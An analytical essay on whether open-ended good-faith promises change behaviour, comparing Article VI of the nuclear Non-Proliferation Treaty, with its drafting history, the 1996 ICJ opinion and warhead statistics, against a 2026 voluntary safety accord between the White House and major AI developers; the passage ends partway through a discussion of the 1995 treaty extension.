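# Do open-ended pledges to pursue safety in good faith ever bind behaviour?

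## What does it mean for an open-ended promise to bind?

An open-ended promise commits a party to make an effort without fixing what the effort must achieve or by when. Unions and employers promise to bargain in good faith, business partners promise their best efforts, and governments promise to work towards goals that none of them can reach alone. Parties may choose open wording because the goal depends on other people's choices, because nobody yet knows how to reach it, or because nobody would sign a firmer text. But open wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a party has broken the promise, and even harder to tell whether the promise changed the party's behaviour.

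The longest-running example is Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and its other parties give up nuclear weapons. Under Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures relating to" an end to the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament (quoted in Burroughs, 2000, *Article VI Versus Declared Nuclear Policies*).

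A much more recent example is the two-page accord on the safety of the most capable AI models that President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies promised "robust internal controls" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

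"Good faith", in a treaty among states, and "robust", in a voluntary commitment by companies, both describe a quality of effort without giving a number or date to check it against. The nearest thing to a deadline in Article VI is "at an early date", which applies to ending the arms race and names no year.

### Duties to try and duties to deliver

Lawyers sort promises by what counts as keeping them. Some create an obligation of conduct, a duty to act in a certain way or make a real effort, whether or not the effort succeeds. A doctor who agrees to treat a patient must do so carefully, but the patient's death alone does not show a breach. Others create an obligation of result, a duty to bring about a stated outcome by whatever means. A builder who agrees to deliver a house has not kept the promise after a year of honest work if the house is only half built.

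The difference is clearest in a dispute. The builder's client only has to point to the missing roof, and the builder then needs an excuse, whereas the patient's family has to show what a careful doctor would have done instead.

This vocabulary comes from French civil law, where the jurist René Demogue gave it its classic form in the 1920s. It reached international law through the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that drafts rules for states. In French usage the duty of conduct is the looser one, as the doctor's case suggests. Roberto Ago, who led the commission's work on state responsibility (the rules on what follows when a state breaks an obligation), reversed this in draft articles in 1976. His duty of conduct was stricter because it dictated the exact steps, while his duty of result left a state free to choose its own means. According to the International Law Commission's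 *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999), the German member Bruno Simma observed that this reversal had gone unnoticed for many years. Simma also thought it an overstatement to call the distinction a classic of civil law generally, since German law had almost no place for it.

Some of the confusion over these terms persists. Burroughs defines an obligation of conduct as one to perform or refrain from a specific action, which is closer to Ago's sense than to the one that fits the doctor. The French scholar Pierre-Marie Dupuy proposed the plainer names "obligation to endeavour" and "obligation to achieve", and Simma asked the commission whether these would help determine when a breach begins.

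The commission eventually dropped the distinction from its articles. James Crawford, the rapporteur who proposed dropping it, argued that a duty's content depends on the rule that creates it, however lawyers classify it. In its 2001 commentary, the commission still accepted that the distinction may help to establish when a breach has occurred.

When a promise names a goal but no date, effort is the only part that anyone can easily judge in the meantime. A builder who misses a contract's completion date is in breach that day. Without a date in the contract, the client has to argue about how long a house should reasonably take, and the builder can prolong that argument. But a doctor who fails to make an effort, for example by ignoring a patient's chart, is in breach immediately.

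Few real promises are purely of one kind. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), comes close because it forbids each nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and a single transfer would break it. Article VI is harder to classify. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, read it as a duty both to negotiate and to reach a result.

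The White House accord is also a mixture. The companies promised to hire an outside auditor and name a board committee, which are steps a company either has or has not taken. They also agreed to keep their models from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). That sounds like a promised result, but it is part of the duty to run controls. A company whose model broke into somebody's server could therefore answer that it had kept its promise, because its controls were robust even though they failed.

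### Good faith and due diligence

A duty to try would be empty if any gesture satisfied it. Lawyers give it content mainly through good faith and due diligence.

Good faith is the legal requirement to carry out a promise honestly and reasonably, without defeating its purpose. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith, even if the treaty never mentions good faith. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also states the requirement explicitly and applies it to negotiations.

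The ICJ has given some idea of what good faith demands. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, a boundary dispute, the court required negotiations to be "meaningful", which they are not when a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam, it held that the parties had to apply their treaty reasonably and "in such a manner that its purpose can be realized". Burroughs's *Good Faith* sets out a longer list that Mohammed Bedjaoui, president of the ICJ when it gave its 1996 opinion, later drew up for the NPT. On his list, a state negotiating in good faith keeps the talks going, looks persistently for a compromise, shares information, avoids deceit, does not break off without justification, and refrains from acts that would make the intended treaty impossible.

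Burroughs concludes from the North Sea and dam rulings that under international law the results of a negotiation matter as well as its manner, whereas under American labour law only the manner matters. Burroughs was speaking for the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, an advocacy group that says the nuclear-weapon states are in breach of Article VI. The two rulings support a weaker conclusion, since both concern how parties must behave while they negotiate or apply a treaty. Decades without a result may be good evidence that a party was not trying, but neither passage makes the lack of a result a breach in itself.

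Due diligence requires the effort one could reasonably expect of a party in that position. A village doctor with a stethoscope and a surgeon in a teaching hospital both owe care, but a judge would expect a scan only from the surgeon. The standard is objective, so sincerity does not satisfy it. It also changes over time, since care that was adequate before a cheap test existed may be negligent afterwards. At the 1999 meeting of the International Law Commission, one member, Mr Economides, complained that many states wrongly believed that obligations of conduct never entailed responsibility. He argued that these were legal duties and that a failure of due diligence could trigger responsibility.

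A party can act in good faith without exercising due diligence, and vice versa. A poorly trained doctor who makes an honest attempt to treat a patient acts in good faith but falls short of due diligence. A government that sends qualified experts to every session of a negotiation, with orders never to change their position, is well prepared but is not negotiating in good faith.

If a judge ever had to apply a phrase like "robust internal controls", due diligence would require controls as strong as those a competent developer with that company's money and knowledge would run. But very few developers work at the frontier, and if all of them are lax, the standard may fall too, unless the judge is willing to find a whole industry careless.

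### Law, enforcement and effect

A promise can "bind" in three senses. It is legally binding if it creates a duty in law, even if no court can hear a complaint about it. It is enforceable if someone entitled to complain can get a ruling and a remedy. It is effective if the party behaves differently from how it would have behaved had it promised nothing. People easily confuse these meanings, and a few invented cases show how much they differ.

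Suppose two states sign a treaty promising to pursue the clean-up of a shared river in good faith, but give no court the power to hear disputes about it. The upstream state then refuses to hold talks and builds no treatment works, so the river stays as dirty as before. That state is in breach of its duty, but no court can rule on the matter, because a court's power to hear a case between states (its jurisdiction) depends on their consent. The promise is legally binding, but it has not changed the state's behaviour.

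A hotel might join a trade association's code of conduct whose drafters expressly ruled out any legal rights or duties. Guests can complain to the association's panel, which can order a refund and expel a hotel that does not pay, so the code is enforceable without being law. If the hotel had always refunded unhappy guests, the code is enforceable but not effective, because joining did not change what the hotel does.

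Finally, a promise can work without law or enforcement behind it. A quarry owner tells a village meeting that blasting will stop during school hours. The villagers have no contract and no panel to complain to, but the owner has to live among them and so pays the crew extra to blast on Saturdays.

The number of court cases can be a misleading measure of whether a pledge changes behaviour. A party that expects to lose in court may comply before anyone complains, so a credible remedy can change behaviour without producing any rulings. There would also be no rulings if no one could sue.

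Article VI is plainly law, but its force is less certain without a judge to enforce it. The law professor Karima Bennoune, quoted in Burroughs's *Good Faith*, observed that states are "rarely held accountable" for violating the Vienna Convention's good faith rule in disarmament and human rights. The White House accord is not law. It creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino reported, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that someone would oversee it, but an overseer who cannot order a remedy does not make it enforceable. If the accord binds the companies at all, it does so by changing what they do.

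### Telling a promise's effect from a prior intention

Whether a promise changed behaviour is the hardest of these questions to answer, because parties tend to promise what they already meant to do. A government that has decided to scrap its old missiles can easily pledge to scrap them, and if it keeps the pledge, it will have complied fully even though the pledge had no effect.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories can overstate a pledge's effect. Suppose ten chemical plants can sign a pledge to admit outside inspectors, and five do. A year later, all five signatories have inspectors but only one of the other plants does, so the pledge seems to have raised the inspection rate from 20% to 100%. But if four of the signatories and none of the others had inspectors before the pledge, each group gained only one. The pledge may have done nothing, and something else, such as a fire at another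 plant, may have led one manager in each group to admit inspectors.

It is also a mistake to assume that a broken promise had no effect. A firm that vows to halve its emissions and cuts them by a third has broken its word, but if it would otherwise have cut nothing, the vow had a large effect. Whether a promise was kept is a separate question from whether it changed behaviour, and when the promise is open-ended, people often disagree even about whether it was kept.

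The accord has this problem. NPR reported that the companies already take some of its steps in some form or had previously promised them. The signatories also said they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". If they meant it, they would probably have run much the same controls without signing anything.

Better evidence would be a sacrifice, timed to the promise, that comparable rivals who made no promise did not make. The sacrifice matters because a party may do easy or profitable things for its own reasons. The timing helps to rule out a course the party had already chosen. If rivals who promised nothing did the same thing in the same month, the likelier cause is some shared pressure, such as an accident, a new law or a fall in price.

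OpenAI's case shows how a single condition can fail. According to NPR, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before its president signed the accord. The halt was presumably expensive, but the signature cannot have caused it unless the company was acting in anticipation of the summit. Earlier pledges might still have played a part.

Even when an act meets every condition, some doubt remains about whether the promise caused it. A party may sign because it is already about to change course, so that one earlier decision explains both the promise and the costly act. Internal records can reduce this doubt if they show managers citing the promise as a reason to do what they would rather have avoided. If the costly behaviour stops soon after the promise lapses, the promise was probably sustaining it.

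Rivals that did not sign may copy a signatory to keep customers or staff, which hides a real effect of the pledge by shrinking the gap between signatories and non-signatories. There may also be no suitable rivals to compare. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the developers that would serve best as comparisons for one another, all signed the accord on the same day.

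## What does Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty require?

Whether the nuclear-weapon states have kept their promise in Article VI depends on what they promised. The treaty's parties have argued about what the promise means from the start at their review conferences, which they normally hold every five years.

The NPT imposes unequal duties. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of their civil nuclear plants by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify this. Those duties are definite, and inspectors can detect violations. In exchange, these states keep their right to civil nuclear technology, with help from states able to give it, and they get the open-ended promise of Article VI, which no inspector checks.

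The law professor Dan Joyner describes the treaty as a contract in which each side made its promises in return for the other's. The Arms Control Association, a US group, published a critical review of Joyner's 2011 book but accepted its account that the nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and that the articles on peaceful use and disarmament were added once non-nuclear states joined the talks. Other writers reject the words "in exchange". Their view, which appears in the Hudson Institute's *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far*, is that governments saw stopping the spread of the bomb as the overriding goal because all of them gained from it. On this view, US diplomats coined the slogan of "three pillars" (non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament) only in the 1980s.

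*Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) suggests that both accounts are partly right. Too few non-nuclear states would have signed a treaty with no commitment to disarm, but most of them preferred even that to no treaty at all, so they had little leverage. They did have pride to protect, and in 1967 Walt Rostow, the US national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador that it was hard to get nations to sign up to "third-class nuclear status". West Germany and Italy objected to a permanent treaty, and the drafters gave it an initial term of 25 years. The parties removed that limit in 1995, making permanent a compromise that many governments had accepted as provisional.

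### The words of the article

Article VI is a single sentence, and lawyers dispute almost every phrase in it.

Article VI applies to "each of the Parties", including Ireland and Mexico as well as the United States and Russia. *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a journal article by Christopher Ford, argues that if the United States is in breach, so are most other parties, since few of them are pursuing any of the negotiations that Article VI mentions. Ford was US Special Representative for Nuclear Nonproliferation when he delivered the official paper *Achieving and Sustaining Nuclear Weapons Elimination* the same year. His argument has some force, but it is weaker for nuclear disarmament than for the other negotiations. As Roscini (2015) notes in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, it would make little sense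 for states without nuclear weapons to negotiate the elimination of those weapons among themselves.

Four nuclear-armed states (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) are outside the treaty, so Article VI could bind them only as customary law, the body of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law obliges them to. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the ICJ's president in 1996, thought it "not unreasonable" to believe that the duty had reached that status, given how often states had endorsed disarmament unanimously at the UN. Roscini disagrees, because the test is what states outside the treaty do and believe, especially those with nuclear weapons, and their conduct does not support Bedjaoui's view. Roscini's position seems better, since a government gives up very little by voting for disarmament in the General Assembly.

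The verb "undertakes" in Article VI expresses a legal duty, and the drafters also used it for the core promises in Articles I and II. But each party undertakes only "to pursue negotiations in good faith", which it can do without ever reaching an agreement or even getting its rivals to negotiate. The drafters required more in Article III, which obliges each non-nuclear state to negotiate and conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA and sets out what the agreement must contain.

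The negotiations must concern "effective measures", which the treaty does not define. Roscini would count unilateral steps as well as treaties. Joyner would exclude arms control, meaning limits or cuts that leave the arsenals in place, because the article refers to "disarmament". Roscini would count arms control as a first step in an honest process towards elimination, but not as a way of putting elimination off indefinitely. On his view, the same missile treaty could be evidence of compliance or of evasion, depending on what its signatories meant to do next. Ford noted that a state that ended an arms race on its own, without seeking any talks, might technically fall short of the article, while a state that sincerely sought talks during a worsening arms race would satisfy it. He thought it would be perverse to hold the first state in breach.

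Article VI attaches the vague phrase "at an early date" to ending the arms race, but gives no timing for nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* describes a general expectation that progress would come as security conditions allowed, but that expectation sets no date after which anyone could complain.

Article VI ends by referring to "a treaty on general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. The article names nuclear disarmament and this general treaty as separate subjects, with no order between them, and the drafting record shows that the diplomat who proposed the article wanted to separate them. The preamble gives some support to another reading, under which nuclear disarmament would have to wait for a general treaty and so might never happen. It refers to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" such a treaty,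 but a preamble only guides the reading of the articles. Ford concluded that no state has to give up all its nuclear weapons before a general treaty exists. *Remarks of John Burroughs* (2026) reports that Russia came close to the same position at the 2026 review conference by calling for nuclear efforts to be "seamlessly integrated" into the general framework.

### How the drafters arrived at a duty to negotiate

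The text came out of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a Geneva forum co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1965 India, Sweden and others proposed that states give up the bomb if the nuclear powers agreed to specific measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of material for weapons, and cuts in the superpowers' arsenals. Both superpowers refused, arguing that a formal link would endanger both non-proliferation and disarmament. Most of the non-aligned members did not insist on a link, and their joint memorandum of September 1965 asked only that the treaty be "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps.

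American allies as well as non-aligned states complained about unequal duties. American officials wrote that countries without the bomb had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. Another US document held by the Archive lists two allies, Japan and Italy, among the most vocal critics, along with India and Sweden. Trivedi (1967), *Non-Aligned Meeting*, the Indian ambassador's report home on a meeting of non-aligned delegations in June 1967, records that the Brazilian delegate asked whether they were ready to sign a treaty that placed no obligations on the nuclear powers.

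In August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. On 19 September the Mexican ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed moving it into the body of the treaty. His speech, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967), is the best evidence of what the core phrase originally meant. He said that demanding specific measures in the near future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. The nuclear powers could not undertake to conclude future agreements with one another, he argued, "but they certainly can undertake to endeavour to do so". He called this an "imperfect obligation" because no sanctions would back it, but thought it amounted to more than a statement of intention. He also objected that the preamble made every nuclear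 measure conditional on a treaty on general disarmament, and he worded his article to avoid that.

The Canadian delegate, E. L. M. Burns, doubted that the change achieved much. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1967), he asked whether an obligation to negotiate for a purpose was "really better than a declaration of intention to achieve that purpose", but Canada would not block the change. Romania wanted "precise legal obligations" to eliminate nuclear weapons. Burns asked in reply whether the nuclear powers could sincerely bind themselves to reach agreements when everyone knew how hard that was. He compared Romania's demand to refusing to vaccinate the healthy until the first smallpox patients had recovered.

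The superpowers adopted the verb from Mexico's proposal but left out its list of disarmament measures. A State Department telegram to the US mission at NATO contains an early version of their text, and comparing it with Mexico's proposal and the final article shows what each side gained.

| | Mexico's proposal, September 1967 | Draft in the US telegram | Final text, March 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
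| Who owes the duty | Nuclear-weapon states | All parties | All parties |
| The duty | Pursue negotiations in good faith "to arrive at further agreements" | Pursue negotiations in good faith | Pursue negotiations in good faith |
| Subjects | Ending tests and manufacture, liquidating stockpiles, eliminating weapons and their delivery systems | "Effective measures" on the nuclear arms race and disarmament | "Effective measures" on the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament |
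| Timing | "With all speed and perseverance" | None | "At an early date", for the arms race only |
| General disarmament | A separate subject | A separate subject | A separate subject |

Article VI first appeared in the superpowers' joint draft of January 1968. Sweden then conceded that it would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" to require states to reach agreements, and turned to tightening the language instead. The US negotiator Gerard Smith later said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". Diplomats still saw some value in the promise. The British minister Fred Mulley told the committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last". Britain also planned to tell the West Germans that regular review conferences would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear", which suggests that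 the drafters expected political pressure to enforce the article.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The question did not mention Article VI. By seven votes to seven, with President Bedjaoui's casting vote, the court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

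The judges then turned to disarmament as a way out of that impasse. In paragraph 98 of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice reasoned that continuing disagreement about such deadly weapons would damage international law itself, and that complete nuclear disarmament seemed the best way to end the disagreement. In paragraph 99 the court quoted Article VI and declared that the article's legal meaning "goes beyond that of a mere obligation of conduct". It described the article as "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, through good-faith negotiations. In the next paragraph it called this a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". In support, the court cited UN resolutions going back to 1946, the principle of good faith, and a 1995 Security Council resolution that urged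 all states to pursue the negotiations. In this part of the opinion it did not discuss the word "pursue", the contrast with Article III or anything that Castañeda had said.

The Court's formal reply, in paragraph 105(2)(F), is worded slightly differently. All fourteen judges agreed there on a duty to "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion negotiations" on nuclear disarmament. That sentence omits both the NPT and the phrase "precise result". Read alone, it obliges states to finish the talks, whereas paragraph 99 obliges them to achieve disarmament itself.

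An advisory opinion answers a question from a UN body. It states the law with authority, but it does not settle a dispute between states, find that a particular country broke the law, or order anyone to do anything. McNeill (1997), *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, written by a Pentagon lawyer who had argued the American side in court, cites Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen's view that such an opinion is "as authoritative a statement of the law" as a judgment between states. McNeill adds that larger majorities carry more influence. This favours the disarmament paragraph, since the court's main answer had the smallest majority possible. Governments can quote an opinion in diplomacy and rely on it in lawsuits, and the Marshall Islands sued nuclear-armed states over the disarmament duty in 2014.

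Ford argued that this part of the opinion deserves almost no weight because nobody had asked the court about Article VI. That made the passage a dictum, a remark on a point not at issue, and he argued that the court may even have exceeded its powers by making it. Judge Stephen Schwebel had already used the word "dictum". The objection is reasonable against paragraph 99, whose reasoning is thin, but weaker against paragraph 105(2)(F), which is part of the court's formal reply and which Schwebel voted for.

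### A duty to conclude, or only to try

Burroughs and Bedjaoui read the court's words literally and hold that states must achieve disarmament as well as negotiate about it. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who voted against the finding that no law comprehensively bans nuclear weapons, also joined the unanimous paragraph. Burroughs concedes that a duty to negotiate does not normally require an agreement. He makes an exception for the NPT because it is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, end the arms race and then eliminate the arsenals. If states could negotiate forever without reaching the last stage, he argues, the first two would lose their purpose. He also thinks that the danger of nuclear war influenced the judges, which helps explain the ruling but is a weaker justification for it.

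Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat and historian of the treaty, gives this reading some support. He wrote that the nuclear-weapon states had committed themselves "to negotiate and, ultimately, to agree" on a path to disarmament. But Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, cites the 1996 opinion as confirmation, so it is hard to know how much he was relying on his memory of the 1960s.

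The most helpful legal rule here is the principle of effectiveness, under which an interpreter choosing between two readings should prefer the one that lets the treaty achieve its purpose. Rietiker (2014), in *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, gives purpose a large role because the NPT treats its two classes of party so differently. But in 1929 the ICJ's predecessor applied a similar rule only where it did not involve "doing violence" to the terms. Reading "pursue" as "conclude" comes close to that, and a duty to make an honest effort already gives the article some effect.

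Ford's best argument against the court's reading concerns who would be in breach. Suppose two neighbours promise to agree on a new fence, and one then refuses ever to discuss it. If the promise was to reach an agreement, both have broken it, including the one who kept trying to negotiate. Ford allowed that the NPT's parties might arguably be in breach as a group, but thought that no single party could be held responsible for the failure without evidence about its own conduct. This does not prove that states could never promise to reach an agreement, but it is a good reason to doubt that they did so without saying so plainly.

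Roscini does not defend the nuclear powers' record but reaches the same conclusion about the text. No state can secure an agreement alone, and international courts had distinguished the duty to negotiate from the duty to agree long before the NPT. In 1931 the ICJ's predecessor held, in a dispute over a railway between Lithuania and Poland, that "an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement". Diplomats who wanted the NPT to depart from that rule had good reason to say so in the treaty.

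The drafting history supports the same reading, though it counts for less than the text because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties treats the record of negotiations as only a supplementary aid. *Nuclear Powers' Disarmament Obligation* (2013), an article in the Leiden Journal of International Law, calls Ford's use of that record "at least questionable" and notes that other scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some parts of the record, such as what the smaller states hoped for, are open to argument, but it is much harder to explain away Castañeda's statement that the nuclear powers could not undertake to conclude agreements, or Sweden's concession a few months later.

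Not every American lawyer agreed with Ford. McNeill called the obligation that the court had described "unquestionable", adding only that concluding negotiations was a dauntingly large and complex task. Even under Ford's reading, states have a legal duty that they can break. He wrote that a party is not complying if it makes no good-faith effort towards negotiations. He acknowledged that applying this test means judging how serious a government is, often from incomplete evidence, because no country will admit to negotiating in bad faith.

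### Whether review conferences changed the meaning

The text and drafting history favour a duty to try, but a treaty's meaning can develop after it is drafted. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. The question for Article VI is whether the documents that review conferences adopt by consensus count as such agreements.

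The main candidate for a definition of Article VI's "effective measures" is the final document of the 2000 review conference, which lists thirteen "practical steps" for implementing the article. The first is to bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, and the sixth is an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely. Joyner has argued that final documents can be agreements on how to interpret the treaty. If so, Roscini observes, the steps would define the "effective measures", and each state's compliance could be checked against them. Roscini leaves the question open and notes that the United States withdrew its support for the steps in 2003.

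Ford accepted that the 2000 conference could have adopted an agreed interpretation but denied that it had. The parties called their list practical steps, placed it in a report, and nowhere wrote that Article VI required each item or that these were the only ways to comply. Several steps also could not work as tests of compliance for most parties, since a country without nuclear weapons has no surplus warhead material to put under inspection. Ford is persuasive about the list as a whole, because governments can agree on a good way to carry out a duty without agreeing that the duty requires that particular way.

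The sixth step is harder to dismiss, and he does not address it separately. It describes disarmament as something "to which all States parties are committed under Article VI". This interprets the article, the nuclear-weapon states joined the consensus on it, and it supports the court's reading better than anything in the drafting record. But it is still a few words in a list of policies, and a state can be committed to a goal without guaranteeing that it will reach it. Washington's later change of mind does not erase what the parties agreed in 2000, but it suggests that at least one of them never saw the phrase as settling the law.

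The Leiden Journal article takes a position between these two. It treats the thirteen steps as politically important but not legally binding, unlike the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely, which bound all parties because they had agreed to that procedure in advance, in Article X. No state therefore has a legal duty to ratify the test-ban treaty, even though it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it. But the parties have repeatedly described ratification as the first step towards carrying out Article VI, so a nuclear-weapon state that declines, as the United States and China had when the article appeared, should at least give detailed reasons. Otherwise, other parties could conclude that it is not acting in good faith.

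This is a modest way to give later practice some legal weight, and it suits a duty to try, because a party that is trying can normally explain why it has not taken an obvious step. The article also suggests that other parties could then invoke the rule that nobody has to perform a contract for someone who does not, to justify their own breaches. For a non-nuclear state, that could mean refusing inspections or building a bomb. One party's failure to explain itself seems unlikely to release others from such definite duties. Ford was already complaining in 2007 that governments used accusations about Article VI as an excuse for ignoring the treaty's rules against proliferation.

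## Did Article VI change what the nuclear powers did?

Even a duty only to try should have some effect on conduct, and the obvious place to look is the number of warheads. Governments keep most of those numbers secret, so the long-run figures are estimates. They come from a year-by-year table for the five nuclear-weapon states by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who spent decades compiling such figures. The Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reprinted the table in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

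| Year | US | USSR / Russia | UK | France | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 (NPT takes effect) | 26,662 | 11,643 | 280 | 36 | 75 | 38,696 |
| 1986 (peak) | 24,401 | 45,000 | 300 | 355 | 425 | 70,481 |
| 1989 (Berlin Wall falls) | 22,380 | 39,000 | 300 | 410 | 435 | 62,525 |
| 1991 (Soviet Union dissolves) | 17,287 | 35,000 | 300 | 540 | 435 | 53,562 |
| 1995 (NPT becomes permanent) | 12,144 | 27,000 | 300 | 500 | 400 | 40,344 |
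| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 225 | 370 | 620 | 11,677 |

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea hold about 510 more, bringing the 2026 world total to 12,187. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives the same total and counts about 9,745 of those warheads in military stockpiles for potential use. The rest are mostly retired American and Russian weapons awaiting dismantlement.

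The five states' combined warhead total rose by more than 80% in the treaty's first sixteen years. The Soviet Union accounted for all of the net growth, while France's arsenal grew about tenfold and China's nearly sixfold from a very low base. The American stockpile shrank slightly over the same period, but it had already peaked at 31,255 in 1967, the year before the NPT opened for signature, according to US Defense Department figures quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*.

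By these estimates, the five nuclear powers still held more warheads in 1995, when the parties met to decide the treaty's future, than in 1970, when it took effect. Their total first fell below the 1970 level in 1996.

### Why the stockpiles fell

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues say the overwhelming portion of the later fall in nuclear arsenals happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit it to current or recent arms control agreements. The older table suggests a smaller share, with just under half of the decline since 1986 falling between 1990 and 2000, but that is still far more than in any other decade.

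The timing favours the end of the Cold War as the main cause. Christopher Ford, whose narrow reading of Article VI the previous section described, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 2019, as a US assistant secretary of state, that the reductions "resulted from the easing of those tensions" and had not caused it (Evans 2020, *Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND)*). Ford's account fits the change from a rise to a fall. Article VI alone is not enough to explain that change, because the nuclear powers were under the same duty in 1975, 1985 and 1995. The decline began three years before the Berlin Wall came down, but relations between Moscow and Washington were improving by then.

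The timing of bilateral treaties also fits the fall in warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991. But these agreements explain less of the fall than their timing suggests. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that arms control agreements have not required anyone to destroy warheads, and have not covered short-range weapons or those in storage. When a treaty took a missile out of service, its government decided what to do with the warhead. The total number of warheads also kept rising for fourteen years after the first US-Soviet limits in 1972.

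The treaties between Washington and Moscow came out of the kind of negotiation that Article VI demands, so the article may have helped persuade the two governments to negotiate. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2020), Robert Einhorn, a former US non-proliferation official, wrote that they pursued reductions primarily because doing so served their own security, but that wanting the NPT to succeed gave them "additional incentive". Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst writing in the same collection, gave most of the credit to superpower arms control and the end of the Cold War, and some to the "moral pressure" that the NPT created. Both admire the NPT, but neither names a particular cut that it produced.

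Cost is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Retiring old weapons saves money, and the Russian government had very little in the 1990s. But a shortage of money does not always lead to smaller arsenals. SIPRI reports that funding problems are delaying American modernisation, and that sanctions and the war in Ukraine seem to have affected Russia's programme. Neither government has responded by giving up weapons. Cost may well have hastened cuts that reduced international tension had already made acceptable.

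Article VI therefore played at most a minor part in changing warhead totals. The case for its influence is stronger on nuclear testing, where the non-nuclear states for once had something the nuclear powers needed.

### The 1995 bargain

When the treaty's 25-year term ended in 1995, Article X required the parties to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States, Russia and most Western governments wanted it to be permanent. American officials worried that unfriendly countries such as Iran and Iraq might seek the bomb, and about what would happen when a fixed period ended. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, were disappointed with the nuclear powers' record and wondered how much they could get in return for an extension.

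The treaty's indefinite extension looks inevitable only in hindsight. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) records a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam where diplomats who had taken part compared memories and documents. Barely half the parties had attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994, and Western diplomats' own counts showed too few votes for indefinite extension. By November, Washington had concluded after internal debate that the United States would have to make concessions, which the diplomats called "meat on the table".

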